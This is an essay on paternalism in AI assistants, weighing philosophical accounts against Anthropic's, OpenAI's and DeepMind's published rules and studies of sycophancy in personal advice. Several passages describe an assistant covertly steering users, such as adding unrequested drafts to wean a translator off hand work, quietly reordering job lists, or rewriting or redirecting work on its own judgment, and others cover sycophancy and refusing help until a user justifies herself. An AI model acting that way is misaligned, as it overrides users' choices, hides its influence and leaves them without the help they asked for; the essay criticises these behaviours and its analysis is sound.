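An assistant can change what the translator wants without anyone intending it, but a developer could also do this deliberately. Suppose a well-meaning company decides that people who work by hand would be happier if they stopped, and trains its assistant to change their minds. Whenever the translator asks for her errors to be marked, the assistant also adds a polished draft of the next page, which she didn't request, so that she gets used to having one.

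This looks like paternalism. Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*: someone interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because he thinks it will be good for her. The extra drafts meet the last two conditions, but it is less clear that they interfere with the translator's liberty, since she can delete them. Dworkin has a similar doubt about a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so the father may not have limited anyone's freedom. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that also covers interfering with how someone makes a decision, and the extra drafts would count under it.

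In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong drops the requirement of interference. On his account, an act is paternalistic if someone tries to improve another person's life because he thinks she would handle the decision badly herself, even with the relevant facts. Quong thinks this is wrong because the negative judgment denies her the standing of an adult who can run her own life. His account suits assistants well, because an assistant that delays, declines or rearranges options takes away very little liberty. It also explains why telling the translator that her rates have fallen isn't paternalistic, since people give facts to those they expect to use them.

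Steering can insult her even when software does it, because people at the company made the judgment when they decided to move users like her away from working by hand. Mills (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, similarly argues that humans remain responsible for the influence of the systems they program.

### Soft and hard paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander may grab him, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg developed this idea into soft paternalism, which allows interference only when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary. If the man knows the bridge is unsafe and freely chooses to cross, a soft paternalist would let him, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him.

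Soft paternalism gives an assistant little reason to do more than talk, because it is already in conversation with the person and can tell them what they don't know. If the student doesn't know that many law firm partners rarely see a courtroom, the assistant can tell her. Sometimes there is reason to do more. Suppose the translator, drunk and furious at two in the morning, tells the assistant to email every client that she is retiring. The assistant could hold the emails until breakfast and ask again. If she still wants them sent, it should send them.

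On most of the theories of preference formation discussed earlier, growing up needing a salary doesn't by itself make the student's ambition involuntary.

Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalists, who correct only people's means, from strong paternalists, who also correct their ends. A weak paternalist may hold back a man who jumps from a window because he expects to float, but not one who jumps because he values spontaneity. The student makes a mistake about means if she wants to argue in court and applies to a firm that only handles mergers. If she knows the hours and would still rather be a tired lawyer than a rested civil servant, only a strong paternalist could object. Even Sarah Conly, who defends coercive paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2012) and would ban cigarettes, wants to help people reach ends they already have.

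### Better off, as judged by themselves

The economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a gentler kind of paternalism in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge presents a choice in a way that predictably affects what people do, without removing any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria manager might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enrol staff in a pension and let them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein point out that the manager has to put the food somewhere, so any arrangement will influence customers. An assistant's developer is in the same position, because if the screen offers the translator both "correct this" and "rewrite this", one has to come first.

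Nudges are supposed to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". This test works well when nobody disputes what the person wants. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of households that overpay for energy because the tariffs are confusing. The energy is identical, so it is safe to assume they would rather pay less. An assistant passes the test just as easily if it points out that the translator is paying twice for the same dictionary.

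The test gives no clear answer about the extra drafts, because they are meant to change the preference she would judge them by. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes a similar case from Sunstein himself. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. If the employer had enrolled her in a different plan, she would have preferred that one.

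*Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) summarizes the economist Robert Sugden's reply that we can't use preferences that depend on the context to decide which context to create. He also thinks that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the test. The narrow reading covers people with a self-control problem, such as a smoker who is trying to quit, so it leaves out the translator, who isn't trying to quit drafting. The wide reading covers her too, but it also lets the company justify the drafts by the approval they produce.

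Another worry is that people may not notice a nudge. Dworkin suggests that a nudge limits someone's autonomy if, once she knew about it, she would reject its influence and it would stop working. By that standard, the company could offer the translator a sample draft and explain why, but it couldn't secretly use the drafts to wear down her attachment. A nudge can still work when people are told about it. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default choice worked just as well when researchers told people it had been chosen because defaults are usually effective.

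### Is there a true preference underneath?

Thaler and Sunstein could say that the right judge is the translator as she would be if she chose without errors, rather than the translator of today or of next year. They describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call the attempt to work out what someone would want under those conditions "preference purification", and they doubt that people always have such preferences.

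One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Students who already had the mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it back. It seems irrational to value a mug at twice as much just because you already have it, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. The translator might likewise want €10,000 a year to give up drafting by hand, but if she had always used machine drafts, she would have paid only €4,000 a year to start drafting by hand. An assistant can point out the gap, but it can't tell which figure is wrong.

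Better reasoning might not close the gap either. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better for him, he makes no error by taking whatever is in front, as Joe does. A translator with the same powers would know how much each way of working pays and how tired it leaves her, and might still find that nothing determines how much a sentence translated by hand is worth.

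*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than to a perfect reasoner hidden inside her. This defence may work in general, but it doesn't help much here, because a translator who accepts a lower income to write her own sentences has attitudes that fit together, and so does one who gives up drafting to earn more.

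Infante and colleagues allow that a professional may sometimes have to make a client's preferences consistent. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only his inconsistent survey answers to go on, and can reasonably build a consistent model from them, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what he really wanted. Unlike the doctor, an assistant that finds the translator's answers inconsistent can ask her about them.

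Sugden would judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people rather than by how well they satisfy preferences. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he argues that opportunity comes before welfare. An assistant that followed him would look for more options for the translator, such as publishers who pay extra for human translation or a short course in interpreting, and let her choose. The assistant wouldn't have to guess her true preference. But it can't show her every option, so somebody still has to decide which ones come first.

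### AI as a choice adviser

Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, thinks AI could do much of this steering well. He describes "choice engines", which ask people about themselves and then make recommendations. A buyer who thinks too little about the future might refuse to spend $800 extra on a car that would save him $8,000 in fuel. A choice engine could show him the saving and still let him buy the car that uses more fuel. Sunstein calls an engine moderately paternalistic if it adds obstacles, such as extra clicks or asking whether he is sure, and highly paternalistic if it blocks the choice or makes it extremely difficult.

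He also explains why advice should differ from person to person. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than the people they are meant to help. A standard warning about the legal job market could likewise frighten a cautious student who has already read the figures and leave an overconfident one unmoved. The average effect might look fine even if both students were worse off.

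Advising on careers is harder than advising on cars. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT which large dog would suit his suburban house, he knew dogs well enough to tell that its list matched his tastes almost perfectly. The student has never been a partner or a public defender, so she can't check a career recommendation the same way, and the assistant has no figure comparable to the $8,000.

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) stresses the argument he finds in Mill that people should be free to choose because they usually know their own situation best. If that were the only reason, a sufficiently well-informed assistant would weaken the case for letting them choose. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that Mill also valued choice because people develop their judgment only by using it. It also objects that with a choice engine, the system rather than the person decides what counts as a bias.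 If the engine classed the translator's love of drafting as mere attachment to the familiar, it would count every step away from drafting as an improvement.

The essay cites an experiment where high-school students with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams they took without it. The experiment measured schoolwork, and people's judgment about their own lives may not fade in the same way. Still, Mill's point is a reason for an assistant not to make the student's decisions for her, even if it would make them well.

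That doesn't mean an assistant should make people think everything through. Sunstein (2014) argues in *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism* that overriding someone's wish not to choose is usually paternalistic too. If the assistant refused to mark the translator's errors until she explained why she still drafts by hand, it would be treating her as if she hadn't thought about it.

### One judgment for millions of people

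A friend who wrongly talks the translator out of drafting has made one mistake. An assistant with the same habit would repeat it wherever it met someone like her. Suppose a million users say they want to work by hand, and 5% of them will seriously regret it. The assistant correctly picks out 80% of those people, but also wrongly picks out 10% of the others. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Picked out for steering | Left alone |
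|---|---|---|
| Will regret working by hand | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Won't regret it | 95,000 | 855,000 |

The assistant is right about most users, but about 70% of the people it steers (95,000 people) would have been fine without steering. Each of them loses a few seconds if the assistant only asks a question, but much more if it gradually talks them out of the way they like to work. Human advisers also make mistakes, but different advisers make different ones, so a person who gets bad advice from one may get better advice from the next.

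Knowing more about each user would reduce these errors. Calboli and Engelen discuss how AI could help public bodies fit nudges to people's own goals by identifying their preferences and finding out which techniques work on whom. But knowing which techniques work on whom is just as useful to someone who wants to manipulate people. And the assistant would still know about the translator's love of drafting mainly from what she had told it.

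Governments also steer people on thin evidence, but voters can remove them. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask when imposing a developer's values on users amounts to coercion. They think an assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. The refusal could become coercive if everyone had to shop through that assistant, so they recommend guarding against monopolies and against AI systems that all have the same values.

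If an assistant openly refuses to help the student with her applications, she can switch to a competitor. Competition does little to protect her from an assistant that quietly puts public-sector jobs at the top of every list, because she sees no reason to switch. Hidden steering therefore needs a better justification than open refusal, even though it may look milder.

Letting the public decide wouldn't fully solve this. Steingrüber and Baum worry that people who disagree deeply could agree only on minimal rules. Even if a large majority voted that translators should use machine drafts, the vote would not clearly give anyone authority over how one translator writes her sentences.

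### What developers stand to gain

Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, warns that self-interested companies could use choice engines to exploit people's biases. In Gans's model, described earlier, the company that sells the machine can charge more once human work means less to the people who do it. A company that charges by use would also earn more if a translator had the assistant write whole chapters rather than check them.

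But developers also profit from ambition. Suppose ten managers have equal chances of getting one director's post. One of them pays €100 a month for a stronger assistant and improves his odds, so the others buy it as well. Their chances are equal again, and the developer earns €1,000 a month more. A developer with many customers like these would lose money if its assistant persuaded them that rank doesn't matter.

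So a developer could profit by weakening the translator's wish and by strengthening the manager's. This doesn't show that any company does either, but it is a good reason not to accept a developer's assurance that steering is for the user's benefit. Deference has the same problem, since an assistant that eagerly serves the manager's ambition also benefits its developer, but the manager can at least see that he asked for the help.

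### When the loss would be severe and permanent

The case for steering is strongest when someone is about to make a disastrous choice she can't undo. Suppose the student wants to borrow €120,000, with her mother's flat as security, to attend a law school whose graduates rarely get jobs at the firms she hopes to join. She has seen the figures and asks the assistant to complete the loan application. If it helps and the plan fails, she may say at forty that it knew better and should have stopped her.

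Dworkin describes a theory on which paternalism is justified if we would all agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motives. Most of us would probably agree to let others delay a suicide attempt for long enough to find out whether we were depressed. Mill similarly thought that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. A large debt could limit what the student can do for twenty years, though it isn't slavery.

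These arguments support some resistance. The assistant should put the risk at the top of its answer, and it could reasonably suggest that she wait a day and talk to her mother before signing. But the arguments don't show that it may steer her away from law.

She might also complain at forty if she learned that the assistant had quietly led her into a safer career. She could object that it was her life and nobody had asked her. Giving up law can be as hard to reverse as taking out a loan, since firms mostly recruit people early in their careers.

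An assistant can oppose a disastrous act without opposing the wish behind it. Suppose the translator says she will stop buying her heart medicine so that she can afford to keep turning down machine work. A hard paternalist has a strong case for intervening here. But the assistant can refuse to help her plan a life without the medicine, and urge her to see her doctor and look for cheaper prescriptions, without trying to make her love drafting less.

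### Positive Alignment

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues argue in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that AI systems should actively help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. The authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in their own names. They compare a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients want her judgment but make the final decision themselves, and call this relationship "scaffolded autonomy".

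Laukkonen and colleagues argue that whether guidance is paternalistic depends on who sets the goal. In "consented guidance", a user authorises the system to help bring her immediate actions into line with her deeper aims. In "technocratic imposition", someone else defines those aims or enforces them on her behalf. The translator's instruction never to draft for her falls under consented guidance, and the company's extra drafts fall under imposition. Laukkonen and colleagues also want people to be able to choose a system that simply follows instructions.

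They would judge an assistant partly by whether people become able to do a task themselves, or to supervise it expertly. By that standard, marking the translator's errors is better than rewriting her sentences. But the standard is a view about what is good for people, and a user who only wants the chapter finished may not share it. If a company trains its assistant to score well on such measures, the company's idea of flourishing will shape the advice before any user has agreed to it.

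Laukkonen and colleagues recognise this danger. They say that a handful of scientists largely decide the values of today's leading models, and that any central attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. They would rather have many communities and organisations adapt the models, so that a parent, for example, could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. They leave open when a system may resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her longer-term flourishing. Consent settles the easy cases, but not that of a student who authorised career guidance at twenty-two and rejects it at twenty-four.

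### What each position allows

The positions differ most over a student and a translator who know the facts and haven't asked for guidance:

| Position | The law student | The translator |
|---|---|---|
| Soft paternalism | Correct false beliefs and check that she is choosing freely, then help | Hold a drunken resignation until morning, but leave her drafting alone |
| Weak paternalism | Steer her away from a firm that would defeat her own aim of arguing in court | Steer her away from methods that spoil the sentences she cares about |
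| Strong, hard paternalism | Steer her away from law if another life would be better for her | Wean her off drafting if she would be better off |
| Quong | Give facts and advice, but don't manage her as if she couldn't use them | The same |
| Thaler and Sunstein | Arrange options openly to suit her aims, and leave all of them available | Put "correct this" first, since that is what she wants now |
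| Sugden | Show her more routes into law and out of it | Find more clients and more kinds of work |
| *Positive Alignment* | Hold her to long-term aims if she has authorised it | Help her keep her skill if she has asked for that |

Only a strong, hard paternalist can defend the extra drafts, and he would need to know that she would be better off without the work she loves. An assistant that sees only her pages and a few invoices is in a poor position to know that.

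## What do the published rules tell assistants to do, and what do assistants do?

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their assistants to consider users' long-term well-being, and both warn against paternalism. Neither would approve of an assistant that secretly tried to wean the translator off her drafts. Their rules settle most ordinary requests about work. They are less clear about a wish like the student's, because an assistant that cares about her future might doubt the choice it is supposed to respect.

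Microsoft published its own rules in September 2026, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world are now writing such documents with little independent guidance on how to do it.

### Anthropic's constitution

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". That clearly includes a career, so the student decides whether to pursue partnership. They also ask Claude to give appropriate weight to her long-term flourishing, which is a reason to mention the ten years of late nights.

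They offer no formula for combining the two. They generally rely on good judgment rather than strict rules, even though this makes Claude less predictable. In one conversation, Claude might mention the hours once and then help with the student's application. In another, it might first ask what she wants her life to look like at forty. It would be hard to show that either response broke the rules.

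Askell and colleagues write that Claude should treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants. To serve people's long-term wellbeing without imposing its own idea of the good life, Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life. For example, people generally regard flattery as corrosive and moralising as disrespectful, and see honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of real care.

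That advice works well for flattery, because flattery was presumably as bad for people in 1800 as it is now. The advice is less helpful for ambition and effort, because most of what people have learned about them comes from economies where human labour was scarce. If the student's wish is suspect for that reason, so is much of the traditional advice about hard work that Claude might use to assess it.

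The constitution is more specific about reliance on Claude, which it treats as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply write it for her. The situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities. The translator's wish to keep her skill is close to this second case, so Claude has a reason to leave the drafting to her even when a finished draft would save her an evening.

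Askell et al. would call the manager's colleagues non-principals, people whose interests Claude should consider although it isn't working for them. In a negotiation, for example, they say Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. So Claude can help the manager prepare for his interview even if a colleague loses the post as a result, but it shouldn't help him lie about her.

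Askell and colleagues also hope that, if the economic benefits of AI are widely shared, people will have more freedom to learn, create, explore and be with those they love. A junior lawyer's working week doesn't fit that picture very well. They are expressing a hope about society, not instructing Claude to talk anyone into a slower life. But they also believe that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its character. A model trained on this passage could therefore be a little cooler towards the student's ambition than towards her brother's plan to travel.

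### OpenAI's new Model Spec

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. A year earlier, OpenAI had described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" for empowering users and developers. The new version starts from five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models have to understand people's intentions and values because instructions don't cover every situation.

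*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds the order of authority much the same. It quotes a new passage on deference, in which OpenAI says that a model fails people in cases they didn't foresee if it follows instructions only literally or tries to win immediate approval. But OpenAI also says that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse".

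OpenAI's solution is for the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, consequences she has overlooked, or a chance to think more carefully. The model may raise these things with her, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. Suppose the model predicts with 90% confidence that the student would give up law if she thought about it for a month. It can tell her what she may have missed, but it must keep helping with the law applications she asked for and can't start writing public health ones instead.

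One of OpenAI's examples is a user who might regret sending an angry email. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The email is arguably one of these, since the user will probably have calmed down by morning and can then decide whether to send it. The student's case is harder because she won't know for years how she will feel about partnership at forty.

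OpenAI had explained in March that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue this goal on their own. That rules out steering the student into public health on the grounds that the world needs epidemiologists more than it needs merger lawyers. In an example from the same commentary, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it insists that the user first justify the venture ethically. Wanting to be a law firm partner is surely no worse than wanting to sell cigarettes, so an assistant that asked the student to justify her ambition before helping would be making the same mistake.

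The assistant can still correct her facts. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. Truthfulness is also among the defaults that a user can change only by explicit instruction, whereas the assistant can adapt its tone to the conversation without one. If the manager is cheerful, the assistant can be cheerful too, but it shouldn't raise its estimate of his chances because of his mood.

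Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the value of human agency as the model strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That suits the translator. A colleague who only wants a chapter finished by Friday might find it tiresome if it meant a lesson with every paragraph, but OpenAI added its guidance on agency as a default, so the colleague could probably switch it off.

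A new section on context covers the translator's saved instruction never to draft for her. The model should use the instruction as evidence of what she wants, but Mowshowitz notes that it shouldn't overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request. If she asks for a two-line reply to her landlord, the assistant can write it, because she gave the instruction to protect her translations.

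For longer projects, the closest guidance is a principle from September 2025 that compares the assistant to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The assistant may act only if the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to the actions, subgoals and costs. An assistant that manages the student's applications for two years would need her agreement before dropping litigation firms from the list, even if the change looked sensible.

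### When the assistant comes from an employer

So far, only the user has given instructions. But the manager may well be using an assistant that his company provides, and both developers rank the business that deploys an assistant above the user.

Suppose the company instructs the assistant not to discuss jobs at other firms. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, but to be less willing the more harm it could do. In their example, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, and Claude should comply and tell customers that it can't discuss it. By analogy, Claude would probably tell the manager that it can't compare his job with one at a competitor. He could then ask at home on his own account and get an answer.

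This matters because a better-paid job elsewhere might be what he needs. An assistant can defer to everything he says he wants and still leave him less informed than his employer wants him to think he is. If the assistant tells him that a subject is off limits, he at least knows to ask about it elsewhere.

### What counts as reflection?

Anthropic's test for whether reliance is acceptable is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. OpenAI also lets its models predict what a person would endorse, but says the prediction doesn't count as the person's decision. Anthropic also tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, so the two companies' rules differ less than they seem to. But a model that relied only on Anthropic's test could conclude that a translator would approve of machine drafts and never ask her.

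Under both tests, it is unclear whether a person reflecting on her wish has to consider how it was formed. OpenAI mentions information, consequences and time to think, which mostly concern a choice's results. Askell and colleagues don't define reflection in their rule about reliance.

The manager's case shows why this could matter. Suppose his father treated anyone who stayed in the same job for ten years as a failure. The manager thinks about the pay, the hours and his chances, and still wants the promotion. Then he realises that he has been trying to impress his father, who died in 2019. He may no longer endorse the wish, although he did after his first round of reflection. Christman and Bruckner would want him to look at this history, whereas on Frankfurt's account it is enough that he now wants to be moved by the ambition.

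If reflection includes thinking about where a preference came from, an assistant has some reason to ask the manager why promotion matters so much to him. Otherwise, asking may just seem nosy. When a developer doesn't specify whether reflection includes origins, the question still gets settled in training. Anthropic has described one part of its training, about relationships, in which a separate instance of Claude grades Claude's answers against the constitution. If Anthropic used the same method for career advice, Claude's own reading of "reflection" would help decide whether origins are included.

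### Google DeepMind's four parties

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, is a study rather than a rulebook, so it doesn't show what Google's models are trained to do. It treats alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society, and holds that an assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them over another. This definition includes the developer's interests, which a rule about deferring to users can easily leave out.

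Applied to the three cases, the documents emphasise different things:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law student | Respect her choice, and raise the hours if they seem likely to harm her | Correct false beliefs about law, then help without asking her to justify herself | Don't limit her choices for the sake of what society needs |
| The manager | Help him compete, but be honest about his rivals | Keep the estimate of his chances accurate, whatever tone he prefers | Don't serve him by harming other people |
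| The translator | Leave the drafting to her, since she wants to keep her skill | Follow her saved instruction wherever it was meant to apply | Don't push machine drafts because they earn the developer more |

None of the three sets of rules would let an assistant overrule a person's informed wish merely because the economy that produced it has changed. They come close to requiring deference in the strict sense.

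### Do models follow their rules?

Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI has admitted that its models fall short of the Model Spec, and Constantin reports that this admission also applies to the October 2026 version.

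The best evidence about advice is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier found 37,657 of these, or roughly 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Professional and career questions made up 26% of that group, just behind health and wellness at 27%.

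Another classifier looked for sycophancy by checking whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. One example of failure was telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

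The text of the study gives no separate sycophancy rate for careers, but its other figures imply that the rate was below about 12%, and it could be much lower. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, or about 4,500, and a quarter of those, about 1,130, were sycophantic. Anthropic says that no other subject had as many sycophantic conversations, so fewer than about 1,130 of the roughly 9,800 career conversations were sycophantic.

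Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. People pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Pushback may not have caused the difference in sycophancy, because people may push back most when Claude is already inclined to agree with them. But Anthropic plausibly suggests that pushback makes Claude more sycophantic because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic and hears only one side of the story.

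Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships and trained two newer models on them, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then gave the models real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic and had each model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, and both new models improved across the other subjects too. Much else changed between the versions, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement. Anthropic has released several models since, and the 9% figure doesn't apply to any of them.

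### Sycophancy is different from deference

A low rate of sycophancy doesn't show how often Claude defers to people's wishes about work, because Claude can avoid sycophancy whether or not it defers. It can mark the translator's errors as she asked without praising her decision to draft by hand. It could also avoid sycophancy while ignoring law students' wishes, by telling them all to choose a more sensible career.

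The measure is hardest to interpret when someone pushes back. If Claude tells the student that firms are hiring fewer beginners and she calls this nonsense without offering evidence, Claude should stick to what it said. If she replies that she knows about the hiring and wants to apply anyway, Claude should stop arguing and help, because the decision is hers. A classifier that rewards a model for holding its position might not distinguish the two cases. Anthropic acknowledges that good guidance also requires honesty and respect for autonomy, which are harder to measure than sycophancy, and has begun to monitor both.

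*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether people endorse their reliance on AI when they reflect on it. The study examined how people hand subjective personal questions to AI models, from forming a belief to making a decision. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, this use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The researchers also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people and showed the donors the results. The donors were often unaware of how much they used AI this way, and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw it.

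Under Anthropic's standard, reliance is a problem if people regret it once they notice it, even if they asked for every answer. Fifty-two volunteers are too few to show how common such regret is, and they weren't reflecting only on careers. But showing people their own record is a better test than having a model guess what they would say.

### Do people act on the advice?

Anthropic notes that the transcripts don't show why people came to Claude, whether it changed their minds, whom they would have asked otherwise, or what they did next. In 22% of cases, people mentioned seeking help elsewhere, including from friends, family and professionals. Others may have done so without mentioning it.

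Anthropic cites a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which people readily followed an AI system's guidance whether the stakes were high or low. But people may follow advice that matches what they already planned to do. A student who asks whether to apply to a law firm, for example, may already have half finished the application and would have sent it whatever the assistant replied.

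The evidence about harm is also indirect. Sharma and colleagues rarely found potential for disempowerment when people asked Claude about careers. Together with the upper limit on sycophancy, this suggests that Claude goes wrong more often on some other topics than on careers, but it doesn't show that its career advice is good.

### The missing test

None of these studies directly tests how assistants respond to work preferences that have outlasted the conditions that formed them. They don't report whether a model mentions automation when someone asks about a career, or whether it favours some occupations over others. The figures on pushing back cover all kinds of guidance, so they don't show how often career advice changes under pressure.

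A researcher could test this fairly easily. Two fictional law students would ask an assistant for the same help with becoming a partner at a firm. One expects firms to hire and pay as they did in 2015, while the other has read the current figures and loves arguing about statutes. The assistant should correct the first student and help the second without a lecture. Each student would then push back twice, first by disputing the figures and then by accepting them but saying she wants to apply anyway. The researcher could then score separately whether the assistant gives way on the facts and whether it gives way on her choice. A third student, who wants to give up law and live quietly on a small income, would show whether the assistant is quicker to question ambition than leisure.

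## How should an assistant respond when asked for help with a career, a promotion or hard work?

The published rules exclude secret steering and needless lectures, but they still allow several responses when the student writes, "Help me apply to a firm where I could make partner." The assistant could write the application and say nothing more, or also mention that firms are probably hiring fewer beginners. It could ask what draws her to partnership, suggest a plan that would also suit a second career, or decide what would be best for her and act on that. A developer could train an assistant to respond in any of these ways.

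### Five policies

An assistant can do as asked and keep its doubts to itself. This assumes that people know their own situation and will ask for advice if they want it. The best argument for this policy is that the assistant knows so little about the person's situation. The student may have spent a year talking to lawyers before she typed her request, and an assistant that takes her at her word avoids wrongly assuming that she hasn't thought it through. The policy fails people who are missing a fact and don't realise it. Ratings won't reveal this, because people are usually pleased to get what they asked for. A developer could find out by giving the fact to a random half of users and comparing how many people in each half change their plans.

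An assistant can also help and state the relevant facts once. This assumes that it has the facts right and that adults can decide what to do with them. The student can read a sentence in a few seconds and ignore it. The usual mistake is in choosing which facts to state. An assistant might warn everyone who wants to join a law firm about recruitment, but never warn people who want to leave law how hard it is to return. Its warnings would all be true, but they would still push people out of the profession. The test proposed earlier would reveal this by comparing its replies to students who want to join law with its replies to students who want to leave.

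Asking questions makes sense if the person hasn't settled what she wants, or if the assistant can't tell, as with the translator's reasons for drafting by hand. But someone who has made up her mind may feel she has to justify herself before she gets any help. Questions can also steer people. "What would you give up to make partner?" and "Would you regret never trying?" could easily lead the same student in opposite directions. A developer could test for this by asking half of users each question and checking whether the two groups end up with different plans. A cruder sign that the questions are failing would be many users replying "just do it".

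An assistant that favours keeping people's options open assumes that they will know more later and still be able to act on it. Kanwal and Tran recommend this when it isn't clear what someone wants, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly want assistants to empower people facing hard choices. The argument is strongest when the economy is changing fast, because nobody can tell the student what law will be like in 2040. But if she keeps her options open by spending half her time on public health courses, law firms may prefer someone who didn't. The policy also discourages any vocation that takes decades to learn, even one that AI doesn't threaten. The policy has failed when a user has three half-built careers, or when the assistant gives the same cautious advice however firmly she says she has decided.

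The last policy is to act on what the assistant judges best. This assumes that the assistant knows what is good for someone and is entitled to act on it. The best argument for the policy is that the assistant will sometimes be right, and that following a bad plan can do real damage. But the objections to steering apply in full, and the user may never notice a mistake because she doesn't see the firms the assistant left off her list. An outside auditor could compare what people asked for with what they got. If students who asked for help with law applied to far fewer law firms than similar students without the assistant, someone should find out why.

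### The same requests answered five ways

Suppose the student asks for a cover letter to a large firm, the manager asks for a plan to win the director's post, and the translator asks for the errors in her draft. The assistant might reply as follows:

| Policy | The law student | The manager | The translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do as asked | "Here's the letter. It opens with your moot court win." | "Here's a three-month plan, starting with the budget project." | "I've marked eleven errors." |
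| State facts once | "Here's the letter. Firms seem to be hiring fewer beginners, so consider applying to several." | "Here's the plan. It takes most weekends, and your rivals may well do the same." | "I've marked eleven errors. Your invoices also show that your page rate has dropped by a fifth." |
| Ask questions | "Do you want to argue in court? This firm mostly does mergers." | "What would the post let you do that you can't do now?" | "Shall I explain the errors or only mark them?" |
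| Keep options open | "Here's the letter. The health-law clinic would help you in either career." | "Here's a plan built on projects that other employers would value too." | "I've marked eleven errors. You could also take one client who wants edited machine drafts." |
| Act on its own judgment | "I've written to the public defender instead. You'd be happier there." | "Here's the plan." (It has left out the weekend work for his family's sake.) | "I've rewritten the page to save you time." |

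The most useful questions are those whose answers change how the assistant helps. If the student wants to argue in court, she needs a letter to a different firm. The translator's answer determines what comments the assistant writes on her draft. But if she only wants her spelling corrected, asking why she still drafts by hand wouldn't change the corrections.

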